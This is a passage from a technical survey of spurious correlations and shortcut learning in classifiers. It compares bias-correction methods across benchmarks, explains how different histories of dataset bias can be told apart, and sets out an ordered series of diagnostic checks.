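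The next table shows gains in average group accuracy over the uncorrected model, in percentage points, calculated from the published results. Average group accuracy counts each combination of label and cue equally. All methods that need cue labels received the correct ones.

| Method | Four datasets, symmetric | Four datasets, asymmetric | Camelyon17, symmetric | Camelyon17, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
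| Deep feature reweighting | 3.9 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Group DRO | 8.2 | 5.1 | 17.3 | 5.6 |
| P-ClArC | 15.2 | 7.6 | 16.8 | 6.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 18.4 | 11.9 | 26.0 | −0.3 |
| CFKD | 25.4 | 15.4 | 23.4 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the four datasets, the methods rank in the same order for both patterns. The interaction between CFKD and deep feature reweighting is 9 points, but CFKD scores higher on both patterns, so knowing the pattern would not change a developer's choice between them. All the gains are smaller for the asymmetric pattern, where the uncorrected models started at 69.8%, compared with 57.6% for the other pattern, and had less room to improve. Delzer and Bender likewise found no clear tendency for some methods to suit one version better.

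On Camelyon17, however, the lead reversed. RR-ClArC beat deep feature reweighting by 18.1 points with the symmetric pattern but trailed it by 6.7 with the asymmetric one, an interaction of 24.8 points. This result is hard to interpret because each version had only one uncorrected model to start from, and the researchers chose settings using a validation set with two images from each rare group.

A second set of runs gives an idea of how unstable the scores are. The researchers replaced the correct cue labels with labels from a clustering tool. For the images of squares, these labels were nearly perfect, so the scores should have stayed about the same. Instead, RR-ClArC rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on the symmetric version, and P-ClArC fell from 85.2% to 76.2% on the asymmetric one. The reversal on Camelyon17 is larger than these swings, but attributing it to the pattern would require repeated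 runs from different starting models.

Even a reliable difference between the patterns would be weak evidence about types of bias. Both patterns come from choosing how many images of each group to include, so they share a mechanism. They also differ in strength, with a correlation between cue and label of 0.96 in the symmetric pattern and 0.55 in the asymmetric one.

The cue itself and the number of counterexamples seem to have mattered more. When gender was the cue for blond hair, CFKD gained 6.4 and 11.0 points on the two versions of the dataset, while no other method gained more than 2.4. Gender shows in many features of a face, and eight images are unlikely to represent them all. In both versions, the model classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly, which left deep feature reweighting with almost no error to learn from. Delzer and Bender took that set from the original training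 images to keep the comparison fair, although the method's developers recommend images the model hasn't seen.

A fifth dataset, Follicles, had far more counterexamples. Its task is to classify ovarian follicles by maturity, and their size is a naturally occurring cue. With 93 training images from each group, deep feature reweighting gained 10.2 points, almost as much as CFKD's 11.4.

CFKD's overall lead also calls for some caution. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so it provided information that the biased training set didn't contain. The other methods had correct cue labels instead. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. Still, CFKD has an advantage by design, because it can create combinations that are missing from the data, while Group DRO and deep feature reweighting need at least some examples of each combination.

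### Benchmarks that disagree

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and broader comparison, evaluated 22 methods on benchmarks with four kinds of shift. These were spurious correlation, attribute imbalance (some values of a cue are rare), class imbalance (some labels are rare), and attributes missing from the training data.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) reanalysed the published scores and found that the best methods often differed from one benchmark to another. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, the portrait dataset, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, another image benchmark. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

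To explain such disagreements, Bell and colleagues measured how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model by ERM and another with weights inversely proportional to group size, then compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the correct labels of the worst group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{images, reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{images, ERM model})}$$

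Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds or adding noise to the birds raised K, while adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it. K therefore reflects the strength of the correlation and how easily a model can use each cue. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made the correct labels less probable.

The reversal between Waterbirds and NICO++ suggests that a method for balancing groups helps less when group imbalance isn't the main problem. This is useful to developers, but the comparison distinguishes datasets only by whether they have a dominant spurious correlation, not by whether confounding, selection or labelling produced it.

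Bell and colleagues also tested a rule for choosing a method. A developer calculates K for a new dataset, finds the benchmark with the closest value and uses the method that did best there. The table compares this rule with always using Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and always using resampling, which had the best average over the benchmarks Bell and colleagues judged valid. The scores are worst-group accuracies, and the last row is calculated from the others.

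| Dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
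| Mean | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

The rule beat constant resampling on five of the eight datasets, which Bell and colleagues count in its favour. But most of these wins were by about a point or less, and it did 7.7 points worse on MetaShift. On average, constant resampling did half a point better. These results don't show that matching the method to the dataset helps, although it may with a better measure of similarity.

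### The case for simple methods

Across all their benchmarks, Bell and colleagues found that reweighting, resampling and Group DRO achieved high worst-group accuracy with little variation, while several more specialized methods did well only under particular conditions. They also cite two benchmarking studies, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) and Joshi and colleagues (2023), which found that ERM can be surprisingly robust if researchers tune its settings well.

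The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On the follicle images, Delzer and Bender's selection procedure picked a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test data. Changing only how the cue's direction was estimated would have raised the score to 81.1%, above the 79.8% of RR-ClArC, which ranked higher than P-ClArC in the comparison. In the asymmetric version of the blond-hair task, validation accuracy was highest with P-ClArC applied at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth.

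A developer with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on more validation images from the rare groups rather than on a new training method. Delzer and Bender similarly regard the scarcity of such images as a major obstacle to choosing reliable models.

This evidence counts more against elaborate methods than against distinguishing types. Balancing succeeds on these benchmarks because researchers know the cue, have labelled it and have at least some counterexamples. It can't supply a combination that is missing from the data or correct wrong labels.

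### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the benchmarks create or strengthen a correlation between the label and a single known cue by controlling which images enter each group. Waterbirds is one example. Bell and colleagues copied its design with urban and rural scenes to build Citybirds, which they used to check their measure. Four of Delzer and Bender's five datasets have quotas for each group, and only the follicle images contain a correlation that the researchers neither created nor strengthened. Jones and colleagues' study is the only one of these comparisons that varies how the bias arises while keeping the images and task the same.

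A dataset with a planted cue may also contain accidental ones. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric version of Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital contained a black bar, and by chance all of them belonged to the same class. The clustering tool grouped images by the bar instead of by the hospital's colour. In the blond-hair data, it grouped portraits by background colour, which suggests that the researchers' sampling had accidentally linked background to hair colour. A remedy could remove the planted cue from such data and still leave the model with another shortcut.

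MultiNLI is the main test of annotation artifacts in the three comparisons. Bell and colleagues found that its ranking of methods was no closer to the rankings from benchmarks with a similar K than to those from other benchmarks, so they consider it unsuitable for comparing remedies for spurious correlations. They add that its creators never intended it for that purpose. None of the three comparisons isolates negative set bias or includes a leaked feature.

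Realistic tests are scarce because, as Jones and colleagues point out, a proper test requires biased training data and unbiased test data for the same task. Researchers rarely know all the biases in real data, and if they had an unbiased dataset, they could train on it instead of using a remedy. Planting a bias in the data avoids this problem but may not reproduce the complexity of a natural one.

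### Types, remedies and evidence

The ratings below apply to the remedy as a response to that particular type. They also take into account experiments from earlier sections.

| Type | Remedy | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data match the data in use | Ordinary training, without hiding the group | A proof, and no gain from hiding the group on eleven pairs (Jones and colleagues) | Strong |
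| Unequal selection, with counterexamples present | Resampling, reweighting or Group DRO | Good results on many benchmarks (Bell and colleagues), but often small gains with eight examples per rare group (Delzer and Bender) | Strong if counterexamples are plentiful |
| A combination of cue and label is missing | Edited or generated counterexamples | About 92% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 15% for deep feature reweighting (Roder and Schweighofer) | Moderate, mainly from planted cues |
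| Added mark | Removing the cue's direction, penalizing it or editing images | Gains of 6 to 28 points with a planted watermark (Delzer and Bender) | Moderate, from one study |
| Device alters the evidence | RR-ClArC or CFKD | Gains of 23 to 26 points on one version of Camelyon17 and none on the other (Delzer and Bender) | Inconsistent |
| Presentation disparity | Hiding the group, if images strongly reveal it | Higher accuracy for the affected group with planted blur (Jones and colleagues) | Weak |
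| Prevalence disparity | Reweighting, if the difference won't persist | Sound in theory, while hiding the group brought little benefit (Jones and colleagues) | Mostly theoretical |
| Annotation disparity | Relabelling by one rule | Sound in theory, but none of these comparisons tested it | Mostly theoretical |
| Annotation artifact | Conditional penalty or training beside a biased model | Gains on language inference tests (Veitch and colleagues, Clark and colleagues) | Moderate, from few datasets |
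| Negative set bias | Adding the missing kinds of negatives | Arithmetic and tests that changed the negatives, but no comparison of remedies | Weak |
| Leakage | Removing the feature or splitting the data again | Corrected reanalyses in which the complex models' advantage all but disappeared (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Strong for correcting the score |

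## How can one find out which type a dataset has?

Wrong labels and unequal selection can produce the same counts in a finished dataset, but wrong labels require relabelling and unequal selection requires reweighting. A developer can use the inputs and labels to measure how strongly a cue correlates with a label, but usually needs information from outside the dataset to find out why they are correlated.

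### Different histories, same data

The odds ratio shows the difficulty in numbers. As in the example of the cow pictures, its value in a dataset is the value before selection multiplied by a factor for selection. For the two hospitals with 600 and 200 positive labels per 1,000 scans, the observed value is

$$\frac{600 \times 800}{400 \times 200} = 6$$

The dataset contains only the product, 6, of two factors: the real difference in disease odds between the hospitals and the effect of how scans were selected. If the whole difference is real because hospital A's patients are sicker, the factors are 6 and 1. If it arises only because A's archive kept too many positive scans, they are 1 and 6. If the disease affects 40% of A's patients but 60% of A's archived scans are positive, they are about 2.67 and 2.25.

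In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues make the same argument by pairing a fair and an unfair example of each disparity. For prevalence, the fair example is Alzheimer's disease in older people, and the unfair one is skin biopsy data affected by unequal access to dermatologists. In both cases, the data show a disease as more common in one group. They write that observational data alone cannot distinguish the two causal structures in a pair, although only the fair difference is worth keeping.

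Doctors can tell which type of bias the Alzheimer's and skin examples each have because they know something about ageing and access to clinics, which can't be learned from the images and labels. Jones and Glocker recommend making such assumptions explicit and falsifiable so that other people can check them.

Finding the type is easier when a developer can already rule out most of the histories that could have produced the dataset. Jones and colleagues accept that tests of conditional independence may be enough to choose among a limited set of causal structures. Suppose a developer knows that both hospitals' scanners show the disease in the same way, and that scans that look alike come from equally ill patients. If one hospital labels more loosely, the two should have the same mix of clear, borderline and normal scans, but different labels on the borderline ones. If A instead has more ill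 patients, its scans should contain more signs of disease, and scans with the same label should look alike at both hospitals. The developer can check these predictions without new data. But if A refers its patients earlier, the second assumption is false, because A's borderline scans show early disease and B's don't.

Data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries, can help in a similar way. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a method by Karlsson and Krijthe for detecting hidden confounders by comparing which variables are independent of each other across datasets with different amounts of confounding. Even with several environments, one still needs assumptions. This method, for example, requires a well-understood causal mechanism.

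### Which information separates which types

Each kind of added information in the table separates different types, and each can mislead.

| Added information | What it can separate | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Records of how cases entered the dataset | A real difference between groups from unequal selection | Records may omit cases that someone rejected early |
| Device and processing metadata | A trace of the device from a difference between patients | One device may serve only one kind of patient |
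| The time when someone stored each feature | Leakage from a cue that will be available in use | A stored time may not show later corrections |
| Blind relabelling of a sample | Label bias from types in which the labels are correct | Experts may share a mistaken rule |
| Data from another site | A local link from one that holds more widely | Both sites may have the same bias |
| Deliberate edits to inputs | A cue that the model uses from one that it ignores | The edit may fail or change the evidence too |

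Device metadata are most useful when two devices serve similar patients. If a hospital assigns patients to two scanners at random, differences between the images come from the scanners. If one scanner is in the emergency department and the other is on the wards, the patients differ too.

Blind relabelling can also distinguish label bias from an annotation artifact, because the artifact remains after relabelling. To find the artifact's origin, a developer needs the instructions given to the writers and a record of who wrote each example.

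Editing an image can test whether a model uses a feature and whether that feature matters to the task. If replacing the grass behind a cow changes the model's answer, the model uses the grass. If people would still label the image "cow", the grass is irrelevant to the task. Neither result shows whether cows in the dataset stand on grass because farmers keep them there or because a search engine ranked such pictures higher.

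The next table applies these checks to the two hospitals, with earlier referral at A as a fourth possible history. Its entries hold if, in the first two histories, the extra positive scans show clear signs of disease, and if the relabelling follows a strict rule that excludes borderline scans.

| Check | Sicker patients | Over-selection | Loose labelling | Earlier referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
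| Positive share among everyone scanned at A, with A's own labels | 60% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Positive share at A and B after blind relabelling | 60% and 20% | 60% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Share of archived patients at A and B whose biopsies show disease | 60% and 20% | 60% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 60% and 20% |
| Predictions after swapping the hospitals' marks | May change | May change | May change | May change |

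Hospital A's full scan log shows whether scans were over-selected. Relabelling the scans separates sicker patients from loose labelling and earlier referral, which both produce borderline scans. Only biopsies or later medical records can then tell those two apart. Swapping the hospital marks on the scans shows whether a model relies on the hospital, but not which history the dataset has, because the hospital helps predict the label under all of them.

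A small sample is enough when the histories differ this much. If readers re-examine 30 of A's positive scans, they should reject about 20 if A labelled loosely and almost none if A's patients have clear disease. Readers disagree with each other, so they should also see scans from B, in random order and without the hospital marks. These should include B's negative scans because the new readers may themselves follow a loose rule, in which case they would accept all of A's positives but change half of B's negatives to positive.

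Jones and colleagues call for documentation of how medical datasets were collected and curated. They also consider it unclear whether an annotation disparity can be detected without a reliable ground truth.

### What detection methods establish

Researchers have published many methods meant to detect shortcuts automatically. Steinmann and colleagues sort these methods into four families, according to whether they use model performance, perturbations, explanations or causal analysis.

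Methods based on *model performance* usually assume that a shortcut is easier to learn than the intended rule. SPARE, for example, clusters a network's outputs early in training to separate the majority of examples from the exceptions. Dagaev and colleagues' method trains a small network and gives less weight to the examples that network learns easily. The assumption is not always right, since an intended cue can also be easy to learn. These methods can also flag suspicious examples without showing what those examples have in common.

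*Perturbation* methods change the input and measure the effect. Sturm tested music classifiers with transformations that shouldn't matter, such as slight changes to the balance of high and low tones. Wang and colleagues removed one band of image frequencies at a time to find networks that relied on only a few of them. Deciding which changes shouldn't matter takes knowledge of the task.

*Explanation* methods show which parts of an input influenced a prediction, often as a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag on the horse pictures this way. Some methods group similar heatmaps so that people don't have to look through thousands of them, but a person has to judge whether a group makes sense. Steinmann and colleagues expect people to remain involved in that judgment, and warn that people are often reluctant to check many examples.

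Causal methods come closest to finding a cue's origin, but they need additional information. Kumar and colleagues use interventional data, in which someone has deliberately set a variable, while Zheng and Makar use extra labels and a causal diagram of how the data arose. If the diagram is wrong about the origin, the analysis can be wrong too.

The first three families therefore mostly show that a model uses a cue. *SpurLens* (2025), for example, automatically finds misleading cues for models that accept images and text, but acknowledges that its method shows when and where models rely on such cues, not the root causes.

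Some tests don't even show that a model uses a feature. A classifier may be able to predict the hospital from a model's internal representation although the model's predictions hardly depend on the hospital. In their synthetic tasks, Sreekumar and Boddeti found that the features a network learned for one variable could depend strongly on the other variable without a large drop in accuracy.

A cheap test of use needs no edited examples. Before generating any, *UNMASK* (2026) screens each suspected cue in a text classifier on examples that have the cue but not the label that usually goes with it. It compares

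$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat y = y_k \mid \text{cue present},\; y \neq y_k)$$

with the corresponding rate when the cue is absent, where ŷ is the prediction and y_k the label associated with the cue. If a model predicts contradiction for 30% of the other sentence pairs with "nobody" and for 5% of those without it, the word deserves a closer look. *UNMASK* runs this screen on training data, which is risky if the model has memorized them. The fully trained Waterbirds model of Sagawa and colleagues got every training image right, so the screen would have found nothing there. Held-out examples avoid this problem.

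A watermark in ImageNet shows how people can get from a model's use of a shortcut to the shortcut's origin. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many training pictures of cartons had Chinese writing across the centre. Heatmaps showed that a ResNet-50 concentrated on the writing, and the model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% when the researchers added a similar watermark to all the validation images. The heatmaps alone could not show the origin. The researchers got an idea of it by reading the text, which gave the names of carton factories or their contact persons. They suspect that the link between the writing and cartons already existed among pictures on the web.

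### Several causes and several cues

One cue can have more than one cause. Suppose that relabelling the hospital scans by one rule, and confirming the new labels with biopsies, lowers A's positive share from 60% to 50%. The scan log then shows that only 40% of all A's patients have the disease, while B's share is 20% throughout. The odds ratio falls from 6 to 4 and then to about 2.67, so

$$6 \approx 1.5 \times 1.5 \times 2.67$$

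The three factors come from labelling, selection and the real difference between the patients. A developer would correct the first two and keep the third. The relabelling has to come first, because nobody can tell how strongly the archive favoured ill patients without knowing who was ill. Jones and colleagues knew of no method for images that could handle fair and unfair differences at the same time, so separate corrections to the data may be the only practical option.

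A dataset can also contain several cues, and a remedy for one that has been found may make a model rely more on another. Li and colleagues tested this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that each show a car in the middle, a background and a second object on the right. The model has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of pictures, independently of each other, so neither matches in only 0.25%.

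The table shows accuracies calculated from the published results for ordinary training and for Group DRO.

| Training | Data like the training data | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
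| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

When only the backgrounds were labelled, accuracy on pictures with a misleading object fell by 17 points, and when only the objects were labelled, accuracy on pictures with a misleading background fell by 18. Testing only the labelled cue would have made either remedy look successful. Worst-group accuracy over all eight combinations of car, background and object would not have revealed the problem either, because pictures where both cues mislead became easier.

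Methods that infer the cue from early training had the same problem. After one pass through the data, the ordinary model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice, one of these methods, made the final model more sensitive to the object when it used the first-pass model, and more sensitive to the background when it used the second-pass model. Li and colleagues did better by training separate last layers on different kinds of edited pictures and combining their answers. This kept accuracy above 90% even when both cues were misleading, but they had to know both cues.

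Alavi later explained the pattern by extending the calculation in which each cue has a vote. If, for example, the car's appearance has a vote of 3, the background 4 and the object 2, then when only the background misleads, the total for the right answer is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model is correct. If training removes the model's reliance on the object, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the model is wrong. When the background and object both mislead, the same change raises the total from −3 to −1, so removing a cue can hurt one group while improving the worst case.

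Alavi's experiments mostly fit this rule. In a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, randomizing the watermark in training lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. The same change raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, and randomizing both cues raised it to 98.2%. In pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted cues, removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

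The eight cues also revealed a weakness in testing by edits. When a model has many cues that agree, changing one rarely changes its answer, because the others still support that answer. A test that counted changed answers found no cue in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the model's score revealed all eight. However, these cues were planted and were independent of each other within each class. If a certain scanner is always found with a certain ward, editing out the scanner's trace leaves the ward's, and the records may not show which trace the model relied on.

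### An order of checks

The costs and the evidence suggest the following order. A developer can stop once all the remaining explanations call for the same remedy.

1. **State the task and search for leakage.** Write down where the model will work and what it will know at that time, then look for duplicates and features recorded too late. This mostly takes reading and simple searches, and a fault here can make the scores in later checks meaningless.
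2. **Read the records and count.** Count the examples of each label by site, device, source, annotator and date. No model is necessary, and the counts show which combinations are missing and which properties to test.
3. **Train small models on incomplete inputs.** Use only the background, the image border or the hypothesis of a sentence pair. This takes some computing, but it can reveal cues that nobody recorded.
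4. **Compare errors on existing examples.** Train the intended model and check held-out examples in which a suspected cue points to the wrong label. This comes before editing because the examples already exist. It fails if the dataset contains no such examples.
5. **Edit the suspected cues, separately and together.** Measure changes in the score as well as in the answer. Editing costs more because people have to inspect the results. In Alavi's tests with generated edits, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits actually changed the type of background. A harmless edit of the same kind, such as replacing one lake with another, shows how much the editing itself affects the model.
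6. **Relabel a sample blind.** This takes experts' time, so it helps to know from the counts and model tests which sites or annotators to compare.
7. **Collect outcomes or new cases.** Biopsies, follow-up records and data from another site are slow and expensive to obtain. They are worth the cost when the cheaper checks leave histories that need different remedies, such as loose labelling and earlier referral.
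8. **Repeat the model tests after each remedy.** Include cues that seemed unimportant before, since the model may now rely on them more. This has to come last because it needs the corrected model.
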